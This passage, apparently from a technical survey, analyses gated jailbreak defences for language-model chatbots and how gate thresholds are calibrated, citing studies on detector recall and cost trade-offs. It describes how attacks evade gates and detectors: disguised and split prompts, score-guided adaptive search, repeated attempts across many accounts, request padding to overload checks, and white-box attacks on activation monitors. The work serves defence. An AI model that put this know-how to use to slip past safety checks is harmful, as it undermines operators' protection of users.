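| The 80 skipped attacks include all 50 that the defence would miss | 30 | 80 |
| The misses are unrelated | 76 | 126 |
| No attack fools both | 80 | 130 |

Let r be the gate's recall and a the defence's recall when it always runs. The share of all attacks that the defence would have caught but the gate misses is at least a − r (or zero, if r is larger) and at most 1 − r. If a is 95% or lower, a gate with 95% recall could in principle miss none of the attacks the defence would have caught.

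A gated defence stops an attack only if the gate and the defence both detect it, much as in DefenSee's "both" rule, so an attack that evades either one gets through. The ideal gate therefore misses only attacks that the defence would also miss. The usual advice is to combine defences that make different mistakes, but that applies when both run on every input and either can block it, because each can then block attacks the other misses.

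Figures in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) show how far real detectors can be from this ideal. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, alone and in combination, on 100 harmful goals. Their test framework, CASCADE, has no gates and applies every defence in a combination to every prompt. Of the defences tested, the small classifier Prompt Guard 2 would be a natural learned-score gate, with WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters, as the defence behind it.

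Luo and Han didn't test that arrangement, but their results set a minimum for its attack success rate, because any attack that gets past Prompt Guard would skip WildGuard. The table gives the share of goals for which Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, produced a harmful answer in one run of each attack, where a run tries every variant once. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Attack | No defence | Prompt Guard on every prompt | WildGuard on every prompt | WildGuard behind Prompt Guard |
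|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 83.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% | about 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 74.20% | 0.00% | 1.00% | about 1% |
| DSN | 79.33% | 36.33% | 2.00% | at least 36% |
| SequentialBreak | 51.67% | 24.75% | 6.83% | at least 25% |
| ReNeLLM | 59.75% | 63.00% | 25.00% | about 60% |

Prompt Guard did not lower ReNeLLM's success rate, and the small rise in the table is probably chance. The gate would not weaken WildGuard's protection against the first two attacks. For DSN and SequentialBreak, it would undo roughly 40% or more of the reduction in success rate that WildGuard achieves alone, and for ReNeLLM nearly all of it. The average success rate over all five attacks would rise from 7% to at least 24%. But the same two guards worked well when both ran on every prompt and either could block. SequentialBreak then succeeded 2.83% of the time and ReNeLLM 16.50%, less than with either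 guard alone.

These figures are for Prompt Guard at the setting it uses to block prompts. With a lower threshold, fewer attacks would skip WildGuard.

### The case against gating

The general case against gates rests on four premises:

1. An input that the gate skips gets no second look.
2. The defence would have caught some of the attacks among those inputs.
3. New attacks resemble the stored examples least, so the gate is most likely to skip them.
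4. Attackers can try again until an attempt gets through.

If all four hold, an attacker with a new method and some patience will get past the gate, however good the defence behind it is.

Luo and Han's figures support the second premise. The usual reply is that a gate can use a much lower threshold than a blocking filter, as in Anthropic's first cascade, because it only has to flag what looks suspicious. A lower threshold helps as long as attacks score at least somewhat higher than ordinary traffic. If an attack scores no higher than a question about the weather, a threshold low enough to catch it would run the defence on nearly all traffic.

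### Protection that remains with the defence off

An attack that gets past the gate can still fail, because the protected model may refuse it. Refusals help most with harmful requests in plain words, which a gate that compares prompts with stored jailbreaks may well miss. In the test by Wong and colleagues, "Show me how to hack into a secure system" scored too low to trigger the gate, but most current chatbots would probably refuse it. When Luo and Han sent their 100 goals in plain words, five times each, at least one try succeeded for 5% of the goals on Claude Sonnet 4, 7% on GPT-4o and 58% on Vicuna.

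Jailbreaks that the gate misses are harder to stop because they are designed to defeat the model's refusals. SequentialBreak places the harmful request among a series of other prompts. With up to 36 queries per goal, it succeeded on 98% of goals against GPT-4o and 60% against Claude Sonnet 4. The model's refusals therefore stop many of the plain harmful requests that the gate misses, but far fewer of the good jailbreaks.

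Both of those models are now old. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, attacks on the most advanced commercial models almost never succeeded. If that holds more widely, it matters less when the gate misses an attack on such a service, at least for published attacks. But the providers of these models run their own safety checks around them, so the pilot runs don't show how well the models would resist attacks without those checks.

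The other backstop is a check on the answer, which can catch harmful content even if the prompt disguised the request. ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite requests in disguised form. When Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter safety model, both screened the prompts, ReNeLLM still succeeded for 48% of the goals on Vicuna, counting a goal if any of up to 80 queries succeeded. Adding two guards that read the answers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, cut the figure to 4%.

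The same addition did not help against SequentialBreak, which went from 19% to 20%. Output guards also use computation. This pair has 15 billion parameters in total and would have to process every answer, including answers to inputs for which the gate skipped the defence. If such a check needs as much computation as the gated defence, the operator saves little computation overall.

### Attack families the gate has not seen

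Some attacks get past a gate because they lack the feature it measures. Luo and Han tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a prompt's wording is under a language model. The DSN attack adds a string of odd, very improbable text, and the filter cut its success rate on Vicuna from 79.33% to 0.67%. The Adaptive attack also adds such a string, but within a written template, and its success rate was 83.27% with or without the filter. SequentialBreak's success rate also stayed the same, at 51.67%. Used as a gate, this filter would trigger the defence on nearly every DSN attack but on hardly any Adaptive or SequentialBreak attacks.

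Embeddings capture more than odd wording, but a single similarity score also detects only some families of attack. In API7's tests, every close paraphrase crossed the threshold, and the attacks it missed used unrelated words.

The most thorough test of unfamiliar attacks comes from web security. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) studied malicious requests to websites rather than jailbreaks, but the setup is the same. A fast check reads every request and either closes it, which means letting it through without further examination, or escalates it to a slower check that uses more computation.

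The attacks came from seven families. One is path traversal, in which a request manipulates a file path to reach files outside the permitted folder. Another is Log4Shell, which exploits a flaw in a widely used logging program. Kisielewicz and colleagues inserted published attack strings into real browsing requests, so that attacks and harmless requests had the same hosts, paths and parameter names. They then withheld one family at a time from all the data they used to fit the fast check and set its thresholds.

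The budget rule is the simplest of several methods compared for deciding what to escalate. It sets the threshold according to how much harmless traffic the slow check can handle. With a budget b of 5%, the threshold is the score that 5% of harmless calibration requests exceed, and every request scoring above it goes to the slow check. In the terms used for the example service, the operator fixes f, the share of harmless inputs that trigger the gate, and accepts whatever gate recall results.

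The conformal rule instead aims to limit missed attacks, and it uses two thresholds. Suppose the operator has 99 known attacks and 99 harmless requests for calibration. To close at most 5% of attacks, the rule takes the fifth-lowest attack score as its first threshold, say 0.30. At or above that score, "attack" is a plausible label. To allow for 1% of harmless requests, it takes the highest harmless score as its second threshold, say 0.45. At or below that score, "harmless" is plausible. The decision then depends on which labels are plausible:

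- A request at 0.20 can only be harmless, so the rule closes it.
- A request at 0.60 can only be an attack, so the rule raises an alert without using the slow check.
- A request at 0.40 could be either, so the rule escalates it.

If the two groups separate cleanly, the first threshold lies above the second, and requests between them fit neither label. The rule escalates these requests too.

With α as the permitted share of closed attacks and n as the number of calibration attacks, the first threshold is the k-th lowest attack score, where

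k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. On average, the rule skips the costly defences for at most a share α of attacks, if new attacks are exchangeable with the calibration attacks (roughly, if they come from the same mix). An attack family the operator has never seen breaks this condition.

The table shows the share of withheld attacks that each fast check escalated with a 5% budget. The last column covers 423 exploits for vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. None of these checks measures similarity to stored examples. The first two are learned-score gates fitted to the six remaining families. The rule set is the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of detection rules. Jev is a commercial model that gives a probability as its answer to a yes-or-no question about each request.

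| Fast check | Path traversal | Cross-site scripting | Log4Shell | Recent exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-sequence classifier | 3% | 88% | 36% | 41% |
| ModernBERT, a small fine-tuned language model | 56% | 98% | 82% | 68% |
| Rule set | 86% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Baseline fitted to harmless traffic only | 46% | 63% | 60% | 11% |
| Jev | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The third premise therefore holds for only some attack families. ModernBERT recognised almost all cross-site scripting without having trained on any, presumably because cross-site scripting has something in common with the families in training. But it escalated 99.8% of a set of path traversal requests when it had trained on that family, and 55.4% of the same requests when it hadn't. The character-sequence classifier's rate fell from 97.3% to 2.1%.

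The result also depended on chance. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data, and the share of withheld traversal attacks it escalated ranged from 50% to 81%. All ten models performed almost equally well on known attack families, so an operator who tested only on those would not have noticed the difference.

The conformal rule's guarantee also failed on withheld attacks. With ModernBERT, the rule closed 1.2% of known attacks but 65% of withheld traversal and 43% of withheld Log4Shell attacks. Escalating the cases the classifier was unsure about would not have helped, because ModernBERT was often confident when it was wrong. Across the ten runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of withheld traversal attacks less than a 5% probability of being attacks.

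The baseline fitted only to harmless traffic resembles a gate that stores only harmless examples. Such a gate doesn't need its operator to have collected examples of each attack family, but the baseline was weaker than ModernBERT on every family in the table and caught just 11% of recent exploits. It looked only at the length and characters of each value, so an embedding might do better. Measuring unfamiliarity helped more when it was added to ModernBERT. Kisielewicz and colleagues took one ModernBERT run and also escalated requests that lay far from everything in its training data, keeping the total budget the same. The share of traversal attacks caught rose from 81% to 87%, and no other family changed by more than 4 points.

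Across three pairs of detectors and all seven families, escalating a request when either detector flagged it never caught significantly more attacks than using the better detector alone. When two detectors share a fixed budget, each must use a stricter threshold, which can cancel the benefit of adding the second.

### Adding a gate in front of Jev

Kisielewicz and colleagues also tested Jev behind a first stage that used less computation and forwarded only the 20% of traffic it ranked highest. Jev then selected which of those requests to escalate, with its threshold set so that about 5% of all harmless traffic reached the slow check.

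With no first stage, 99% of withheld traversal attacks reached the slow check. That fell to 79% with ModernBERT in front and to 19% with the character-sequence classifier, which did about as well as a random draw of 20% of traffic would have. Jev was equally capable in all three cases, but the first stages didn't pass every attack on to it.

This experiment also tests the argument that a gate only needs to flag suspicious requests. The ModernBERT run escalated 53% of traversal attacks when it could escalate 5% of all traffic, and must have escalated at least 79% when the limit was 20%. Lowering the threshold caught much of what had been missed because this classifier still ranked many of the attacks above ordinary requests. The character-sequence classifier ranked the attacks barely higher than harmless requests, so lowering its threshold caught only slightly more of them than escalating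 extra requests at random would have.

The rule set, which had no attack data to train on, was a much better first stage. At least 89% of every withheld family reached the slow check, including 97% of traversal, while Jev ran on only a fifth of harmless traffic. But the rules did worse on the recent exploits, sending only 73% to the slow check, against 98% with Jev alone. Only 29% of exploits that bypass a login reached the slow check. The rule set gave 80% of the login-bypass exploits a score of zero because they contain nothing that looks malicious. A jailbreak in calm, ordinary language could pose the same problem for a similarity gate.

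Jev's makers don't disclose its training data, which may include these public attack strings, so the withheld families may not have been new to it. It did escalate all nine test exploits published after its release, but that is a small sample. On an older dataset with synthetic harmless traffic, Jev escalated only 10% of one withheld family, because it also scored the harmless requests as suspicious, and staying within the budget then required a higher threshold.

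A detector can also reach high recall by relying on the wrong cue. Kisielewicz and colleagues took 62 exploit requests and replaced the malicious part of each with a legitimate value, such as a search term. Jev still escalated 37% of these harmless copies. A version of ModernBERT trained on older exploits escalated 89% of them, so it had mostly learned what requests from a scanning tool look like. Similarly, a similarity gate that relied on a familiar role-play template could trigger on harmless uses of the template and miss the same harmful request written without it.

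These percentages don't carry over directly to jailbreaks, which vary more freely in wording than web attacks do. The closest comparison for a similarity gate is AdaShield-A, where attacks succeeded about ten percentage points more often on subjects missing from its pool, a much smaller effect than the loss of path traversal.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose the gate misses each attempt with probability m, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts skips the defence is

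1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If the gate misses 5% of attack attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. If the model complies with a quarter of the attempts that skip the defence, the chance that at least one both skips it and succeeds is about 22%.

But attempts are rarely independent. A similarity gate normally gives the same prompt the same score every time, so sending it 20 times gives no better chance of passing the gate than sending it once. Small changes in wording change the embedding only slightly. An average miss rate can also hide large differences between attackers. If one attacker in ten has a method that the gate misses half the time, and the gate always catches the other nine, the average miss rate is still 5%. After 20 attempts each, only about 10% of attackers have got past the gate, compared with 64% if every attempt had an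 independent 5% chance.

Luo and Han's results show how much this matters. The Adaptive attack sends the same prompt for a given goal each time, and the target's answer varies. The third column below shows what independent tries with equal chances would give:

| Target | Success per try | Success over 15 tries, if independent | Success over 15 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 50% | 9% |
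| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 85% | 44% |
| Vicuna-7B with gpt-oss-safeguard screening prompts | 10.2% | 80% | 18% |

Most of the successful attacks came from a minority of goals that worked repeatedly. The last row is the most relevant to a gate. A screening model that rejects a prompt once will usually reject it again.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than we would predict by treating attempts as independent, because later attempts are more likely to work than the first. Rewording an attack doesn't always help (EDDF let through about as many reworded attacks as originals), but it gives the attacker new chances that repeating the same prompt doesn't. Persistence also has limits. Anthropic's red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the production cascade in 198,000 queries.

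The service could also count how often each account triggers the gate and, after the third trigger, run the defence on everything that account sends. If the gate misses 5% of attacks, an attacker triggers it an average of 19 times before the first miss. Under this rule, the attacker has to get past the gate before the third trigger, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Counting gate triggers would also catch many harmless users. In the example service, where 8% of harmless queries trigger the gate, about a fifth of harmless users would reach three triggers within 20 queries. It's better to count only inputs that the defence judges to be attacks. If the defence recognises 95% of the attacks it receives, the attacker's chance rises only to about 15%, and few harmless users should reach the limit.

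According to Luo and Han, Anthropic already applies stricter filters to accounts flagged for repeated violations. Attackers can weaken this defence by opening more accounts. If attempts are independent, seven accounts would bring the chance of a gate miss back up to about 66%.

### Attackers who know the gate

An adaptive attacker adjusts each attempt to the defence in place. Kisielewicz and colleagues simulated one with an automated search that made small changes to an attack, read the score after each query and kept the changes that lowered it. Of 99 attacks that Jev had escalated, the search got 19% past it within 100 queries and 43% within 300. Against two weaker models, the search succeeded with every attack they had originally escalated, taking a median of seven queries.

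Many of the successes against Jev were unreliable, because its answers vary slightly from call to call and the search tended to stop at a request just below the threshold. When Kisielewicz and colleagues sent the successful requests five more times, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers. Only 18 of the original 99 attacks still got past it in most answers. Clef, a similar model, gave identical answers every time. Of 72 attacks on Clef, 26% got past it within 150 queries, and all of those still got past it later. A little randomness in a gate therefore makes a discovered weakness less dependable, but it also gives an attacker a reason to resend the same prompt.

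A gate that triggers less often is easier to beat this way. With a budget of 1% instead of 5%, the search found a version below Jev's threshold for 71% of the attacks that Jev escalated at that budget. At 0.1%, it did so for all of them. A very low trigger rate therefore saves computation but loses more protection against adaptive attackers than tests with fixed attacks would suggest.

The search relied on the score, which a chatbot does not need to show users. Hiding the score makes this kind of search harder, but attackers can still tell from a longer wait that the defence has run. Running the defence while the chatbot generates its answer removes that clue if the defence finishes first. Finding requests that get past one gate and reusing them on another seems less promising for attackers, since only 5% of the requests that got past Jev also got past Clef.

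Attackers can also make a gate trigger too often. When Kisielewicz and colleagues added about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters to harmless requests, Clef escalated 97% of them instead of about 4%. A slow check that can handle ten requests a second would reach capacity at about ten of these padded requests a second, compared with about 200 ordinary ones. If an overloaded service then lets inputs through unchecked, attackers can get past the defence by flooding it, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to queue or refuse excess inputs.

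Attackers who can inspect the model and its detector are even more dangerous. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attack full access to both and had it search for prompts that fooled both at once. Four earlier detectors that read the model's internal values each caught at most 28% of these attacks. One of them, HiddenDetect, scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its activations and a stored refusal direction. It caught 83% of ordinary automated attacks, but when the attacks were designed to evade it, it caught only 4% on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna.

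Their own detector, MTK, held up better. It compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples, none of which are jailbreaks:

1. At every layer of the protected model, MTK ranks all 1,600 examples by how close their last-token activations are to the prompt's.
2. It records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless examples.
3. A small anomaly detector, trained on harmless prompts, checks whether the resulting list of ranks looks normal.

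Harmless prompts tend to stay close to harmless examples in every layer, while jailbreaks tend to lie nearer to malicious examples in some layers and move towards harmless ones in later layers, as the disguise takes effect. To evade MTK, an attacker has to match the ranks of a harmless prompt across all layers and still make the jailbreak work.

With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, MTK caught 95% of ordinary automated attacks on Llama 2. It caught 76% of attacks designed to evade it on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. Some attacks that evade a detector still fail against the model, so the share that went undetected and obtained a harmful answer was lower, at 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna. For the four earlier detectors, that share averaged 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna.

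MTK would suit a gate quite well. The protected model computes the activations anyway, and on a 7-billion-parameter model the comparisons take roughly half a billion operations, a few per cent of what the model uses on a single token. MTK also raised false alarms on only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, although a quarter of its stored harmless examples were prompts of that kind.

The inventors ran these tests themselves, and there is good reason to be cautious about such results. Derya and Sunar (2026) showed in *Revisiting JBShield* that adaptive attackers can defeat a detector that requires two signals at once, although its designers had reported that no attack adapted to it succeeded.

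Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures, at several layers and tokens, how strongly a prompt's activations point in the direction linked to refusal, and flags prompts whose pattern fits neither ordinary harmless requests nor plainly harmful ones. Their best attack designed with full knowledge of this detector succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Independent researchers have not yet tried to break this detector either.

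Few attackers of a commercial chatbot have the access that these tests assume, because the provider keeps the model's internal values and the gate's stored examples private. Operators of open models can't rely on this secrecy, since anyone can download the same model and practise attacks on it. If MTK were the gate on Llama 2 and attackers had full knowledge of it, the gate and the defence behind it could together catch at most 76% of attacks, even if the defence were perfect.

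## How thresholds are chosen and tested

A gate's recall and trigger rate both depend on its threshold. Operators set the threshold using several methods, which offer different guarantees and rely on different assumptions about future traffic.

### Values picked by hand or by search

The quickest way to choose a threshold is to score a few attacks and a few harmless requests and pick a number between the two sets of scores, as API7 did for its setup guide. The threshold works on other inputs only if the examples are typical and the two sets of scores don't overlap.

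A search uses more data. The operator scores a large set of labelled attacks and harmless inputs (the calibration data), tries many thresholds τ and keeps the one with the lowest weighted error:

E(τ) = w₁ × (share of attacks below τ) + w₂ × (share of harmless inputs above τ)

DefenSee's grid search was a version of this with equal weights. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a larger search, for a learned-score detector that combines a prompt score with a response score. The search covers 99 ways of weighting the two scores, each with many thresholds, and compares the share of harmful examples missed with the share of harmless ones rejected. The chosen weight and threshold stay fixed for all tests.

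A search guarantees only that no other candidate threshold did better on the calibration data. The more candidates it tries, the more likely the best result is partly due to chance. The result also depends on the weights, which are implicit in some measures. *Reflex-Guard*, for example, recommends the threshold with the highest F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. Just over half of Reflex-Guard's test prompts were harmful, and its best classifier had a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 95.2%, which implies that it flagged about 6% of harmless prompts. On the example service, where one query in a thousand is an attack, the same rates would give a precision of about 1.5%. Maximising F1 there would lead to a much higher threshold and more missed attacks. Yet a gate with a precision of 1.5% can be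 very useful, because the defence clears most of the harmless queries that the gate flags.

### A budget for harmless triggers

An operator with limited computing power can use the budget rule from Kisielewicz and colleagues' tests, which limits the share of harmless inputs that may trigger the defence but does not guarantee any level of gate recall. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, this limit also roughly sets the overall trigger rate and the computation used, but only if the calibration prompts resemble the real traffic.

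*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on five detectors. One was MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with 1,600 stored examples. The threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. It was then applied to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the protected model. Used as a gate, MTK would have run the defence on harmless prompts 2.3 to 5.4 times as often as planned. A sample of 200 gives an imprecise threshold, but sampling error alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

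When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on ToxicChat instead, the rate on other ToxicChat prompts was close to 5%. But MTK then detected far fewer attacks, because many of its earlier detections had depended on exceeding the budget. Its average detection rate over twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3.

The average also hides large differences between families. At this threshold, MTK detected only 11.4% of SAA attacks (which combine a written template with a suffix found by automated search) on Llama 2. These attacks had very similar scores, most of them just below the threshold. Lowering it so that 7.6% of harmless prompts triggered the detector, instead of 5.4%, would have caught all of them. An operator who looks only at a single budget could easily miss that a small change in threshold would affect recall this much, so it's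 worth plotting recall for each family against a range of budgets. At a budget of 1%, none of the four detectors that use the model's internal values caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model.

### A required recall on known attacks

The operator can also start from a target for gate recall. To catch 95% of 100 known attacks, the operator sets the highest threshold that at least 95 of them reach. This gives the lowest trigger rate for that target, but the rate may still be too high if the scores of attacks and harmless inputs overlap.

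A detector that catches 95 of 100 test attacks could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 89% to 98%, even if future attacks come from the same mix. *SALLIE* (2026), which describes a detector for text and image attacks, reports no misses among 646 harmful image inputs in one test, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.57% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

With several gates in a row, the operator must choose which threshold to relax. *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (2015) describes an older method for chains of simple classifiers. At each step, the method adjusts the stage where a small change saves the most computation per detection lost, stopping when the overall detection rate reaches the required minimum.

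A gate that answers only "block" or "allow" has no threshold to adjust, but if it is a language model, its instructions can be made stricter or looser. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for the instructions that let the most harmless requests through while keeping a statistically certified limit on missed attacks. The same approach could be used to choose the instructions for a small model used as a gate.

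### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns a required recall into a guarantee. In the rule that Kisielewicz and colleagues tested, the lower threshold is the k-th lowest of n calibration attack scores, with k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. A simple argument about ranks shows why the average share of missed attacks is then at most α:

1. Put the n calibration attacks and one new attack in order of score.
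2. If the new attack comes from the same mix as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places.
3. It falls below the k-th calibration score only if it takes one of the lowest k places.
4. The chance of that is at most k / (n + 1), which is at most α.

The limit on missed attacks holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but the gate then triggers on most harmless traffic.

A strict limit on the miss rate requires many calibration attacks, at least 999 for a limit of 0.1%. With fewer, k is 0 and the gate has to trigger on everything. The limit also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With 99 attacks and α = 5%, there is about a 5% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 9%. With 999 attacks and the same α, there is about a 5% chance that it exceeds about 6%.

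The second step failed for the attack families that Kisielewicz and colleagues withheld. It also fails against adaptive attackers, because they choose prompts to score below the threshold.

Trying many settings and keeping the best one also weakens the guarantee, because its good result may be luck. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for cascades in which each language model either answers a question or passes it on. Its method constructs candidate settings on one set of data, chooses between them on a second and certifies the chosen one on a third. If any of these steps fails, the system uses a fallback fixed in advance. For a gate, the obvious fallback is to run the defence on every input.

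Sun and colleagues limit the share of all queries for which the cascade accepts a wrong answer, and their main comparison allows 45%. On the example service, only 0.1% of queries are attacks, so a gate that never ran the defence would satisfy a limit of 1% of all queries while missing every attack. To protect against rare attacks, the limit would have to apply to attacks alone.

If a gate also scores an answer while the model writes it, the operator has to calibrate the threshold on whole answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety signal falls below a fixed threshold. The signal has more chances to fall that low in a long answer, so a limit on false alarms at each step doesn't limit them for the whole answer. The operator can set that limit by calibrating the threshold on the lowest signal in each answer.

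### A threshold for each stored example

A single threshold suits some stored examples better than others. A stored question about baking bread can safely cover many similar questions, but one about how a poison works may be close to a request to make the poison. Semantic caches, which store past prompts with their answers and reuse an answer when a new prompt is similar enough, have the same problem. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues) points out that a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee that the reused answers are correct. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) summarises vCache's evidence that the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily and that the best threshold varies widely from one embedding to another.

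vCache, published in 2025, instead learns from experience how similar a prompt must be to each stored one. Its procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Find the stored prompt closest to the new one.
2. Use that prompt's record of past comparisons to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right at this similarity.
3. If the record is too thin or the risk too high for the operator's error limit, call the language model, compare its answer with the stored one and add the result to the record.
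4. Otherwise, reuse the stored answer.

A gate could treat its stored harmless requests in this way. Skipping the defence would correspond to reusing an answer, and a skip would be correct if the defence would have passed the input anyway. If the matching stored prompt had no record, the gate would always run the defence, which is a safe starting point.

vCache's guarantee limits disagreement with the language model, not errors against the truth. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a similar cache, though not an exact copy, and between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong because the model's own answers were often wrong. For a gate, this limitation matters less. If the defence would have missed an attack anyway, skipping the defence loses nothing.

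The rarity of attacks is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the defence has checked 1,000 inputs close to one stored request and flagged none. The true share of attacks among such inputs could still be as high as about 0.37%, nearly four times the base rate of the example service. Few stored requests would collect enough comparisons to show that skipping is safe. An attacker could also send harmless lookalikes to make inputs close to one stored request appear safe, then send an attack that resembles it.

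### A threshold derived from costs

None of these methods says how many missed attacks are acceptable. The answer depends on what a missed attack costs compared with a run of the defence. For an input with a given score, let

- p be the chance that it is an attack,
- s the defence's recall,
- L the loss from a missed attack,
- c the cost of running the defence,
- q the share of harmless inputs that the defence refuses, and
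- H the cost of refusing a harmless user.

Running the defence prevents an expected loss of p × s × L. It costs c, plus an expected (1 − p) × q × H in harmless refusals. The gate should therefore run the defence when

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × q × H

Suppose a run costs $0.002, the defence catches 90% of attacks, a missed attack costs $1,000 and refusals cost nothing. The defence should then run whenever p, the probability that an input is an attack, exceeds 0.002 / 900, or about 2 in a million. If a missed attack costs $1 million, the threshold falls to about 2 in a billion. No realistic amount of data could show that a group of inputs contains so few attacks, so under this rule the defence should almost always run when the potential harm is severe.

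Refusing harmless inputs can change the break-even chance more than computation does. JailGuard added refusals at a rate of 26.4%. If the defence refuses harmless inputs at that rate and each refusal costs $0.50, the break-even chance rises from 2 in a million to about 149 in a million. L should be smaller if the protected model itself refuses many attacks, because an attack that skips the defence then often does no harm.

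The chance p comes from the base rate b and from how common the score is in each group:

p / (1 − p) = b / (1 − b) × (share of attacks with this score) / (share of harmless inputs with this score)

If 0.1% of inputs are attacks, the chance that a given input is an attack falls to 2.2 in a million when its score is about 450 times as common among harmless inputs as among attacks. A gate can safely skip an input only if its score meets that ratio.

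The table applies this to the example service, with one million queries and 1,000 attacks. As in the earlier calculation, the defence catches 95% of the attacks it receives and each run costs $0.002. The rates for the thresholds are invented.

| Threshold | Gate recall | Harmless queries that trigger | Runs of the defence | Attacks stopped, on average | Extra runs per further attack stopped | Cost per further attack stopped |
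|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 75% | 1% | 10,740 | 713 | 15 | $0.03 |
| 0.70 | 92% | 8% | 80,840 | 874 | 434 | $0.87 |
| 0.60 | 98.5% | 30% | 300,685 | 936 | 3,560 | $7.12 |
| Always on | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 950 | 49,075 | $98 |

Running the defence on everything costs an average of $2.11 per attack stopped, which makes the last step look much cheaper than it is. Each of the final 14 or so attacks costs $98. If a missed attack costs $5, the operator should stop at 0.70. At $50, the best choice is 0.60, and at $1,000 it is to run the defence on every query. (The always-on option also saves the gate's own checks, which the table leaves out.)

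Counting the cost of refused harmless queries can again reverse the decision. With JailGuard's refusal rate and a cost of $0.50 per refusal, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 costs about $477 per additional attack stopped, and going from 0.60 to running the defence on every query costs about $6,600. If a missed attack causes a loss of $1,000, a threshold of 0.60 would then be better than running the defence on every query. This assumes that the defence refuses low-scoring harmless queries as often as high-scoring ones. If it refuses them less often, going from 0.60 to every query costs less.

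A common alternative is to escalate only the cases the gate is unsure about. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a learned-score cascade that escalates inputs whose estimated chance of being harmful is within a set margin of 0.5. A margin of 0.15 covers inputs between 0.35 and 0.65. An input with a 10% chance of being an attack would therefore skip the second stage, although that chance is 45,000 times the break-even figure above. Escalating by uncertainty works well only when false positives and false negatives are about equally harmful.

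The same objection applies to some methods that train the whole cascade at once. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) sets a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and adds a further penalty for each classifier used. Penalising all errors equally is sensible for ordinary classification, but a gate needs a much larger penalty for a missed attack than for a needless refusal.

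The cost rule also needs p to be a real probability, but cosine similarities and classifier outputs usually are not. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. On one test, the scores of a version of Prompt Guard 2 differed from the actual frequency of attacks by an average of only 0.062 over all inputs. On the attacks alone, the average gap was 0.907, which means the detector gave them an average score of about 0.09. Part of that gap may be due to how hard the attacks were to recognise, because even a well-calibrated detector gives low scores to attacks that look harmless. But an operator who saw only the overall figure would expect far better protection than the detector provided.

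### When one threshold doesn't suit every attack

Scores from trained classifiers like those in *Reflex-Guard* can differ widely between kinds of attack, and so can scores from a similarity gate. The two kinds that its best classifier caught at the default threshold of 0.25 scored well above it. Attacks with machine-generated suffixes averaged 0.79, and attacks in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, averaged 0.63. Without decoding the Base64 text first, the classifier caught only 7% of those attacks.

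It caught none of 60 DrAttack prompts, which split a harmful request into parts and place them in a harmless-looking template. Their average score was 0.05, and a lower threshold caught them:

| Threshold | Recall on harmful prompts in general | DrAttack prompts caught, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 98.7% | 60 |
| 0.04 | 98.1% | 45 |
| 0.05 | 97.6% | 35 |
| 0.06 | 97.0% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 95.9% | 0 |

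The exact numbers are doubtful. If most DrAttack scores lie between 0.019 and 0.023, as the paper reports elsewhere, a threshold of 0.03 would catch hardly any of them. The paper also reports that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. If so, a threshold of 0.03 would catch more of every kind of attack with no false alarms, and there would be no reason to keep the default at 0.25. But a precision of 95.2% at the default means that some harmless prompts scored above 0.25. The threshold of 0.03 also seems to have been chosen using the same 60 prompts that it then caught. Even a perfect result on 60 new prompts would be consistent with a miss rate of about 6%.

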